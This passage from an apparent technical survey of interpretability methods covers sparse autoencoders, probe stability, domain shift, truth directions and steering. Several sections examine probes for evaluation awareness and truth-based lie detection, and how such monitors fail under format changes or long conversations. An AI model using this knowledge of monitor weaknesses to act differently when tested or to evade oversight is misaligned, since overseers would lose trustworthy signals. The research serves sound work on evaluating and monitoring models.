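Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two ways. Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that many features of larger SAEs were combinations of features from smaller ones, so those features were not indivisible. They recommend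 either looking for canonical units by another method or choosing the SAE width that suits the task.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a large fixed dictionary, and that different sparse codes always give clearly different activations. If the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, the dictionary is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

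Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, so the central result concerns small dictionaries. Peng and colleagues call it the recovery principle. An SAE with m features approximately recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and C is a constant. T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common one. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones.

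In one of their examples, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by using a single word for both, but would then need an awkward combination to describe a tree on its own. If the two also occur apart, separate words describe the scenes more efficiently.

The guarantee covers few atoms. Suppose the shares fall with the square of the rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. Then T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the theorem guarantees only about √m atoms, up to a constant factor. For 4,096 features, √m is 64. The theorem therefore explains why a common core should persist, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

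Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search or comparison. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of features for one model and 69% for the other had a matching direction at every larger width. When they compared activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%, so some features that matched in direction did not match in activation.

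They also trained SAEs on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar data alone did not explain the agreement. But one of the five was the full collection, and the texts it shared with the others may have increased the match for some pairs.

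The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return in a larger dictionary. This happened for words beginning with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the general "a" feature was active, for each of three two-letter beginnings.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

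When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features, as in the example with pets. A researcher who changes only the width could miss this, so a width test should also vary the number of active features.

The training method also affects whether a feature stays the same when the dictionary gets wider. In an image model, Choi and colleagues found that a "golden retriever" feature in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a larger one, including fur, tails and muzzles. In contrast, two ordinary SAEs kept almost the same general feature at both widths.

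Leask and colleagues' finding that smaller dictionaries are incomplete fits the recovery principle, but whether features can be divided further is disputed. Peng and colleagues broke down a mixed "transform" feature from a 4,096-feature SAE into separate features from their largest SAE for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometry. They treated the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the atoms, but a larger one might divide those features too. Agreement across widths may also come partly from the SAEs' shared training objective.

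### How 70% and 30% can both be right

The 70% and 30% figures are shares of dictionaries of different sizes. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which would be only 2.2% of a dictionary of 131,072 features if all of them also appeared there. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in a dictionary of that larger width is about 39,000 features. A small core can therefore persist at every width while most features in a large dictionary change with the seed.

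Song and colleagues found that common features return more reliably across seeds than rare ones, and Peng and colleagues found that common features also persist more often across widths. Both results are consistent with a stable set of common features and a long tail of rarer ones that training does not fully determine.

The studies also differ too much for a direct comparison to be reliable. Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder directions to match, while the 70% figure uses only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also read activations token by token inside a language model, whereas Peng and colleagues read one final vector for each text. An embedding model learns to place similar texts close together, which may make its features easier to recover. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next. Until someone does, the 70% figure should not serve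 as an estimate for features such as evaluation awareness inside a chat model.

### Seeds and supervised probes

Seeds matter less for most probes. A difference of means has no seed, and logistic regression with a standard penalty has one best solution, so different starting values should lead to almost the same direction. Some variation remains if the researcher stops training early or samples the examples at random.

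*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compares this variation with differences between models. Its probes predict a model's loss on the next token. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and that loss, after controlling for the model's stated confidence and the length of the activation.

Across seven probe seeds, the score ranged from 0.225 to 0.288 for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.084 to 0.102 for Llama 3.2 3B. The lowest score for Qwen is more than twice the highest for Llama, so the choice of seed cannot explain the gap.

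Probes trained with different seeds can agree closely and still be wrong. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael found that probes trained on fewer than 450 examples per activation entry agreed closely on a score near the floor. With more than 600 examples per entry, the score rose to about 0.22, so the earlier probes had agreed because they all had too little data.

Retraining the probe also does not test the effect of the model's seed. The closest comparison in Carmichael's study is between Pythia-1.4B and a version of the same design trained on data with duplicates removed. They scored 0.106 and 0.100, while Pythia models with other numbers of layers and attention heads scored between 0.21 and 0.38. This suggests that the design matters more than the training run, but this comparison covers only two runs, and their training data differed.

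The study has no retrained copies of the Qwen and Llama models, so the gap between them describes only those two models. It does not extend to their families, since the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, as high as the best Qwen probe.

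## Changing the prompt distribution

A direction that works with new seeds may still fail on new prompts. Suppose an evaluator fits a direction to multiple-choice exams and ordinary chats, then applies it to coding tasks, where its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.56. The drop could mean that the model doesn't recognise coding tests, but it could also have several other causes.

To test a signal's domain stability, the evaluator must distinguish these causes. A domain is a set of prompts that share features such as format, topic, task, and conversation history.

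### Why a decoder fails on new prompts

Suppose an activation has two entries, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Test prompts average (2, 0) and ordinary prompts (0, 0). The evaluator uses the direction (1, 0) and calls any prompt with a score above 1 a test. With noise of this kind,

AUROC = Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀSw))

Here w is the direction, δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, S is the covariance within each group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. In a new domain, four things can go wrong:

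- The prompts contain less information about testing. The averages are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0), so the AUROC is 0.56 and no other direction does better.
- The threshold shifts. The averages are (5, 0) and (3, 0). The AUROC is still 0.92, but nearly every ordinary prompt scores above 1.
- The direction changes. The averages are (0, 2) and (0, 0). The old direction has an AUROC of 0.5, but (0, 1) would reach 0.92.
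- The signal was a feature of the format. The first entry responds to multiple-choice options, which every test prompt in the original data had. An ordinary multiple-choice question then averages (2, 0), and a test without options averages (0, 0).

Refitting the decoder on labelled prompts from the new domain, and scoring it on others from that domain, separates most of these cases.

| Cause | Original decoder | Refitted decoder | Further check |
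|---|---|---|---|
| Less information | AUROC falls | AUROC is also low | Estimate the ceiling |
| Threshold shift | AUROC holds, accuracy falls | Same direction, new threshold | Reset only the threshold |
| Direction change | AUROC falls | AUROC is high | Compare with a text-only floor |
| Format feature | Scores follow the format | High only if format or another cue still predicts the label | Vary format and label separately |

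A low score after refitting is ambiguous unless we know the ceiling, which Garg's headroom calculation takes into account. If a careful reader could still identify the tests from the prompts, the model either did not extract the information or stores it in a form that the decoder cannot read.

Threshold shifts are easy to miss because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a direction that detects violations of written rules. When they used one threshold for all domains, false-positive rates rose to between 77% and 94%. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens text, had an AUROC of 0.908 on their compliance cases, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804.

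Comparing transfer in both directions can reveal an extra cue in one domain. Suppose domain A pairs testing with multiple-choice format, and the group means differ by (2, 6), mostly because of format. In domain B, every prompt is free-form, and the group means differ by (2, 0). The difference of means from A has an AUROC of 0.67 on B, while the one from B has an AUROC of 0.92 on A. An evaluator who tried only A to B might conclude that the model represents testing differently in the two domains, although the first entry carries the same signal in both.

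### Evaluation-awareness probes under controlled format

Most studies of evaluation awareness take their test prompts from benchmarks and their ordinary prompts from chats, so format and context vary together. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova varied them separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the ordinary prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats. To get ordinary prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova used a language model to rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The test prompts in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark built from dialogues.

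A standard probe was trained on the usual two groups, with 1,076 prompts in each and matched lengths, and a paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark format, test | Casual format, test | Benchmark format, ordinary | Casual format, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
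| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

For the standard probe, changing the format moved this share by about 97 percentage points on average, and changing the context moved it by about 2. For the paired probe, format moved it by about 3 points and context by about 96. The standard probe was not responding to formal language alone, because it classified almost none of the ordinary prompts as tests when they had an academic tone but no benchmark structure.

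Some of the rewritten prompts already contained answers, an accidental difference between the groups that hid part of the format effect. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%.

The standard probe's failure is well established for this model, but the paired probe's success is harder to interpret. All the ordinary prompts still came from ShareGPT and all the tests from other collections, so the paired probe could have learned to recognise the source. It classified every opening line from a dialogue as a test, although such lines give little reason to suspect one. It also classified none of 920 evaluation prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. These results fit source recognition better than a general signal for testing.

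The confound can remain even with a new benchmark. Heidari and colleagues scored their directions on MASK, an honesty benchmark not in their calibration data, but the ordinary prompts were still real chats, so benchmark style could separate the two groups.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested models' own judgements on Devbunova's four-way dataset. The researchers asked models whether a prompt came from an evaluation and computed an AUROC from the answers. In 32 runs on 5,733 prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both models classified most benchmark-formatted prompts as evaluations, whether or not they were.

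This changes how to read the standard probe's 94.5% error rate, which comes from the same Llama model. If the model classifies multiple-choice questions as tests, a probe that labels them tests may be correctly reporting the model's mistaken judgement. To check this, an evaluator could look only at benchmark-format prompts and see whether the probe's score is higher on those the model classifies as tests. An evaluator who wants to know how the model classifies a prompt should compare the probe with that judgement as well as with the prompt's true origin.

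The same study also found a signal that survived rewording. On a different set of evaluation and deployment questions, rewrites that preserved the meaning lowered Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewrites of unseen prompts. The researchers conclude that the representation does not depend on format. However, the rewrites kept each question's content, so the probe could have relied on a difference in content between the two groups, which makes this a weaker test than the crossed dataset.

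The study compared six measures of evaluation awareness or related behaviour across models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising evaluations changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently (−0.79). Performance on ordinary transcripts did not correlate significantly with performance on the crossed dataset (−0.18) or with probe scores (−0.11). A model's rank on one measure is therefore a weak predictor of its rank on another.

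### A format control that removes the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a probe that seemed to identify how a model reasons. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

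Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever they could predict from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A probe trained on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The control cannot support that conclusion, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Suppose one entry of the activation encoded the type of reasoning, with averages of 5, 3 and 1 for the three types. Removing the effect of the benchmark subtracts each group's average, so every group then averages zero, and a linear probe would do about as well as guessing. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

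The original accuracy is still poor evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. A probe for the benchmark's name also reached 100%, and the two probes had the same task under different labels. The number of options can't fully explain the accuracy, which stayed near perfect when the researchers compared only the two benchmarks with four options. Vocabulary or topic could explain the rest. A fair test would need several types of reasoning within one benchmark, or the same type in several benchmarks.

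### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A domain can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and read the activation at the answer token. For each question they compared the scores of the two answers:

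margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

They summed the margins over all questions. A shift that raises both answers' scores equally does not change the margin, so a negative margin means the order of the two scores has reversed and cannot come from a change of threshold.

A short "opposite day" prompt with examples of reversed answers made the margin negative for basic science questions. A direction for ethics also reversed. Perhaps the original direction represented which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to work whether or not the expected answers were reversed.

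The refitted direction still reversed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on related questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

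These results have two plausible readings. Either the direction no longer means "factual" for the affected questions, or it now represents what is true within a role or premise that the conversation established. The second reading fits several of the results:

- When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin changed sign with the side that the model was playing.
- Conversations written by other models had much the same effect as the model's own.
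- Science-fiction stories, which present their claims as fiction, had a much weaker effect.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* had also found that placing a premise before a statement can change a truth probe's output for that statement. But the two interpretations overlap, because if the direction now represents truth within a role, it no longer has the meaning a lie detector needs.

Refitting the probe only on the affected questions would not distinguish the two readings, because reversing the old direction would already give good scores. A better test would be to train one probe on general and affected questions together, then score it on new questions of both kinds and in new conversations. If the probe ranked the factual answer highest throughout, the activations would still contain a factual signal separate from the role. If only the role predicted the scores on affected questions,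 this would support the second reading.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed. Prompting made the model adopt the character in every identity test but changed the truth representation little. Even additional training on each character raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The chat format shifted all the raw scores, so they compared differences between statements.

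Sturgeon and colleagues did see a smaller effect of the role. False claims that the character would have believed scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the model had already discussed the disputed claims and appeared to endorse them, which may explain why their effect was larger. The two studies also used different models and questions, and Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A monitor that works on short prompts therefore needs separate tests on long conversations, especially on claims that the model has already made.

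### How far truth directions generalise

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, provide evidence that truth directions become more consistent in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, such as "Paris is not in Australia". The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

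Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. On the trained model, probes fitted to simple statements also transferred to question answering. For a set of trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. A probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct.

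The evidence on negation is weaker than the counts suggest, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, and a later layer might have given them more successes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of the instruction-tuned version. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it generalised well. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation and one that does not each explained about a third of the variation related to truth.

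Poulis and colleagues then made the tasks harder while keeping the topic fixed. The easiest statements said that one city was in a country, and harder ones said how many cities in a list were in that country. At layer 25, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negations, to pairs of facts and to lists of two cities, which the model can check without counting. They transferred much worse to lists of five. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a refitted probe reached 0.82. That gap is evidence that the direction changed, because the activations still contained information that the original probe missed.

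Arithmetic failed in a different way. Even a probe trained on the same kind of sum scored only 0.59 on sums with three operations, preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. A score of 1 was possible, because the equation itself determines whether it is true. The model had probably either not worked out the answer by that point or stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

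Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But such instructions helped some probes generalise. With them, probes trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on single facts, negations and pairs of facts. Probes can therefore transfer well within one kind of prompt even when the directions for two kinds of prompt are far apart.

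The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the effect. The models had between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might handle longer lists or sums better. The results show that a single truth direction does not cover all the tasks in these models, but they don't show where one would stop working in more capable models.

### Poor transfer and a shared direction

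Domains may share a common direction even when probes transfer poorly between them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth at a time in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on the others. The probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

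One transfer failure probably comes from the labels. In one dataset, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction, and Ying and colleagues label it a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it may have partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

The joint probe's success does not prove that the model uses one shared truth signal. Suppose truth adds 2 to only the first entry in one domain and to only the second entry in another. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, a probe trained on either domain has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other. The direction (1, 1) reaches 0.84 on both by adding the two separate signals. Ying and colleagues mention such a combination as a possible explanation of their results. Leaving one domain out of the training data tests for this, because a probe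 that only combines separate signals would not have learned the missing domain's signal.

Ying and colleagues also explained most of the differences in transfer geometrically. They compared two probes by the correlation between their scores in the test domain. This correlation explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains this relationship and gives a formula for a probe's AUROC on a new task. The comparison requires a probe already fitted to the new domain, so it helps to diagnose a failure but cannot predict one before labelled data from that domain are available.

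### Crossing format, topic and task

An evaluator can combine these checks in one design. For evaluation awareness, the design could cross context (test or ordinary), format (multiple-choice or free-form), topic (medicine or software) and task (answering a question or summarising a document). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups. With 100 prompts per group, the evaluator would need 1,600 prompts.

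The groups should share source texts as far as possible. If the evaluator uses the same texts for every group and has one model rewrite them all, neither the source nor the rewriting style predicts the label. All versions of a text should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the probe cannot succeed by memorizing the text.

The test prompts still need some clue that they are tests, such as a mention of a grader, an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. Using several such clues in every format, topic and task prevents any single clue from standing in for testing in general. The evaluator should also keep one clue out of the training data and use it only in the final test.

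Next, the evaluator holds out one format, topic or task, trains the decoder on the rest and tests it on the held-out group. For each held-out group, the evaluator reports the AUROC, the accuracy at the original threshold, the AUROC after refitting and the score of a text-only classifier. Averages can hide important failures, so the report should also include the results for the worst group.

The held-out prompts must differ enough from the rest to test whether a direction generalizes. Sadhu and colleagues left out one of eleven datasets at a time, and their direction's average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they fitted it to the dataset they tested it on. A text-only classifier also scored 0.728. When they left out every safety dataset or every compliance dataset, the scores fell to about chance, so leaving out one dataset at a time had made the direction look more general than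 it was.

Changing one factor at a time requires fewer test conditions but can miss failures that appear only when factors change together. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured each of its three factors separately. Probes trained on textbook-style language lost an average of 0.095 AUROC when tested on three other styles. This average does not show whether the loss would be larger in an unfamiliar specialty, which a crossed design would measure by varying style and specialty together.

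Some claims are about a combination of a rule and a case, as when a compliance detector should judge whether the case breaks that particular rule. Sadhu and colleagues crossed two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted the label. None of the fast detectors they tested, including their own direction, properly accounted for the rule.

### Stating the domain of a claim

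A claim should cover only the kinds of prompt on which the decoder worked without refitting. If the decoder gives yes-or-no answers, it must also have worked at its original threshold. The claim should list the factors that the researcher varied, those that stayed fixed and the kinds of prompt on which the decoder failed. These factors should include conversation length, because a direction can reverse between the first turn and a later one.

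Researchers who test a decoder on two formats need to test many more before making a claim about formats in general, just as they need to test many wordings before making a claim about contrast prompts in general. If the decoder works in a new domain only after refitting, they can say that the information is decodable in both domains, but not that one direction represents it in both.

Under the rule, Poulis and colleagues' results support a claim like "In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25, without an instruction, a direction fitted to single facts about cities also ranks negated facts and pairs of facts by truth, but does much worse on counts over five cities." Devbunova's results support the claim that the standard probe separates benchmark-style prompts from casual ones in the same model. That claim does not extend to tests that look like ordinary conversation, because the probe classified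 none of the casual test prompts as tests.

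## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A signal can pass all the tests so far even if the model never uses it. If an earlier layer records whether the prompt contains answer options and no later layer uses that record, any good decoder will still find it, with every seed and in every domain. Only intervening on the activation can show that the record doesn't affect the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

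Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1, so that the score is h·v. Three interventions are common:

- **Removal** replaces h with h − (h·v)v. The score becomes zero and everything at right angles to v stays the same. If the behaviour weakens, the model needed something along v.
- **Addition** replaces h with h + αv, which raises the score by the dose α. If the behaviour appears, a push along v is enough to produce it.
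- **Swapping** gives prompt B the score of prompt A, by replacing B's activation with h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v. If v carries the property, the model should now respond to B as if B had A's value of it.

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score is 2. Removal gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, and adding a dose of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5. Swapping in the score of a prompt that scores 5 also gives (3.8, 3.4), so a swap is an addition whose dose comes from a real prompt.

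Removing a signal that the model uses can leave the behaviour intact, because the model has another route to the same output. Removal can also disrupt the behaviour simply by pushing scores far outside their normal range. If natural scores run from 4 to 6, setting every score to the average of 5 is a better test than setting it to zero. Adding a direction shows that the model can respond to it, but not that the model ordinarily does.

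### Controls of equal size, and the effect of dose

Almost any large change to an activation will disturb the output, so the researcher should repeat the intervention with a random direction, a direction orthogonal to v, and v itself at the wrong layer, keeping the change the same length each time.

In a large model, the random and orthogonal controls are nearly the same, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with v. A stricter orthogonal control is the direction for another property, such as formality, after subtracting its projection onto v.

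When the test removes a direction v from an activation h, the control can easily change h by a different amount. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's score on a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so a control that removes a random direction will have little effect, whatever v does. A fairer control subtracts a vector of the same length as the one removed, but in a random direction r, giving h − (h·v)r.

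The effect of v should grow with the dose over the range of natural scores, reverse when the sign of the dose reverses, and exceed the effect of the controls. The effect need not be linear, because a model that already refuses 95% of requests can refuse only slightly more. Very large doses tend to break the output whichever direction is used, so the most useful doses are those at which v has an effect and the controls don't.

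### Visible patterns in latent reasoning

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues applied tests of this kind to latent reasoning models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). Instead of writing out its reasoning before answering, such a model feeds its own activation back in as the next input, up to six times in this study. Coconut is one such model. Coconut's developers had reported that when it followed links through a graph, these fed-back activations, or "latent thoughts", seemed to hold several candidate routes at once and then narrow towards the right one, like a breadth-first search.

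Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 Small, including a control with Coconut's training curriculum but with learned tokens in place of the fed-back activations. The control showed the same search-like pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that feedback produces a search. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy (%):

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
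|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI (another latent reasoning model) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with learned tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on the task where it did not need its continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without them. When Coconut was trained with the altered curriculum, removing them raised arithmetic accuracy, so the thoughts affected the answers but made them less accurate.

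A swapping test gave similar results. The researchers ran each model on a prompt with a different answer, restored the original activations at chosen positions, and measured how far the output returned to the original. On the graph task, restoring the prompt positions recovered a great deal, but restoring the thoughts recovered nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

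The researchers also found the subspace of each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and multiplied the part of the thought inside it by factors from 0 to 100. On the graph task, large factors changed the answers of Coconut and the learned-token control more often than the same factors did in a random subspace. The thoughts could therefore influence answers that did not depend on them. On arithmetic, erasing the sensitive part reduced accuracy and erasing a random part did not, but amplifying either part changed answers about equally often. The random subspaces had the same number of dimensions as the sensitive ones, but not necessarily the same share of the activation, so the lack of harm from erasing the random part is weaker evidence than it looks.

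### Why successful steering does not single out a direction

Even a direction that beats all its controls may not be the only one that would. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each entry of the activation. For a small dose,

change in output ≈ αJv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering results cannot identify v, because adding any multiple of v₀ gives another vector that works equally well.

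A model with two activation entries, a and b, and one output shows both the argument and its limits:

y = a + b²

At the activation (0, 0), J is (1, 0). Let v = (1, 0) and v₀ = (0, 1). Then v + v₀ = (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from v. At a dose of 0.1, v raises the output by 0.10 and v + v₀ raises it by 0.11. At a dose of 2, v raises it by 2 and v + v₀ raises it by 6. The two vectors have nearly the same effect only at small doses, so a full dose curve would distinguish them.

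A second prompt would also distinguish the vectors. If its activation is (0, 1), J is (1, 2), and the first-order effects are 1 and 3 per unit of dose. But if the output were y = a, no dose or prompt could distinguish them.

The ambiguity applies to steering but not to reading. The activation (0, 1) scores 0 on v and 1 on v + v₀, so a set of contrast prompts can still provide evidence that one of them is the better decoder, but successful steering doesn't confirm that choice.

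How much this matters depends on the size of the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the output, at 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. These ranks would leave 98.6% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 93.2% of Qwen's 2,048 with no effect, although they also give the range as 86–94%. They estimated the ranks from how activations vary across 200 prompts, but a model may well respond to directions in which its activations rarely vary.

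There is also evidence against an exact null space. J has one row for each word in the vocabulary, which is more than enough for every direction to have some effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignored. More plausibly, many directions have weak effects, which small doses and coarse measures of behaviour would miss.

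### The steering experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument by steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a middle layer, using difference-of-means directions for formality, politeness and humour. They compared steering with each direction v to steering with v plus a random orthogonal vector, and scored the generated text by marker words and stylistic features. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

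They present this as evidence that v and the altered vector are equivalent, but steering with the random vector alone gave 96% to 101% of the score that v gave. A vector in the null space should do nothing by itself, so if v had an effect, the score should have fallen back to the unsteered level without it. The simplest reading is that neither v nor the random vector had an effect on the trait that the scoring could detect.

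The other results don't rule this out. At doses from 0 to 2, the formality scores for the two vectors stayed within 0.023 of each other, which would also happen if neither vector had any effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the two sets of scores to correlate highly, but the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Random variation in the generated text may have lowered them. The researchers also kept the altered vector at about the same length as v. Adding an orthogonal vector always increases the length, so they must have added a small one or rescaled the sum. If they added a small one, similar results would be unsurprising.

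The algebra does not depend on these experiments. It is still unknown how much of a typical steering vector lies in directions that have no effect on the model.

### What varied prompts and added constraints recover

Each prompt has its own Jacobian, and v₀ stays invisible only if it lies in the null space of all of them. More prompts therefore help only if their null spaces differ. In the example, a thousand prompts with the activation (0, 0) leave the ambiguity in place, but one with (0, 1) removes it. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect prompts to share most of their null space, so a researcher should choose prompts from different tasks and domains instead of adding similar ones. Measuring later layers as well as the output can also help, because v₀ may change activations in those layers without changing the output.

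Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make the direction unique up to scale, such as statistically independent traits, a sparse steering vector, or a known relation between the directions at successive layers. They did not test these assumptions.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove such a result for sparse shift autoencoders, which explain the difference between two texts' activations with as few concept changes as possible. The guarantee has three main conditions:

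- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The varying concepts have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than activation entries.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in each of the others.

For example, with the concepts testing, format and topic, the third condition holds if some pairs differ in testing and format, some in testing and topic, and some in format and topic, even though no pair differs in only one concept. The recovered direction is the one along which natural activations move when the concept changes, which steering does not establish. An intervention is still needed to find out whether the model uses that direction.

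### The dispute over swapping along a direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping can succeed along a direction the model does not ordinarily use, even though it seems safer than adding an arbitrary amount. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry does not affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

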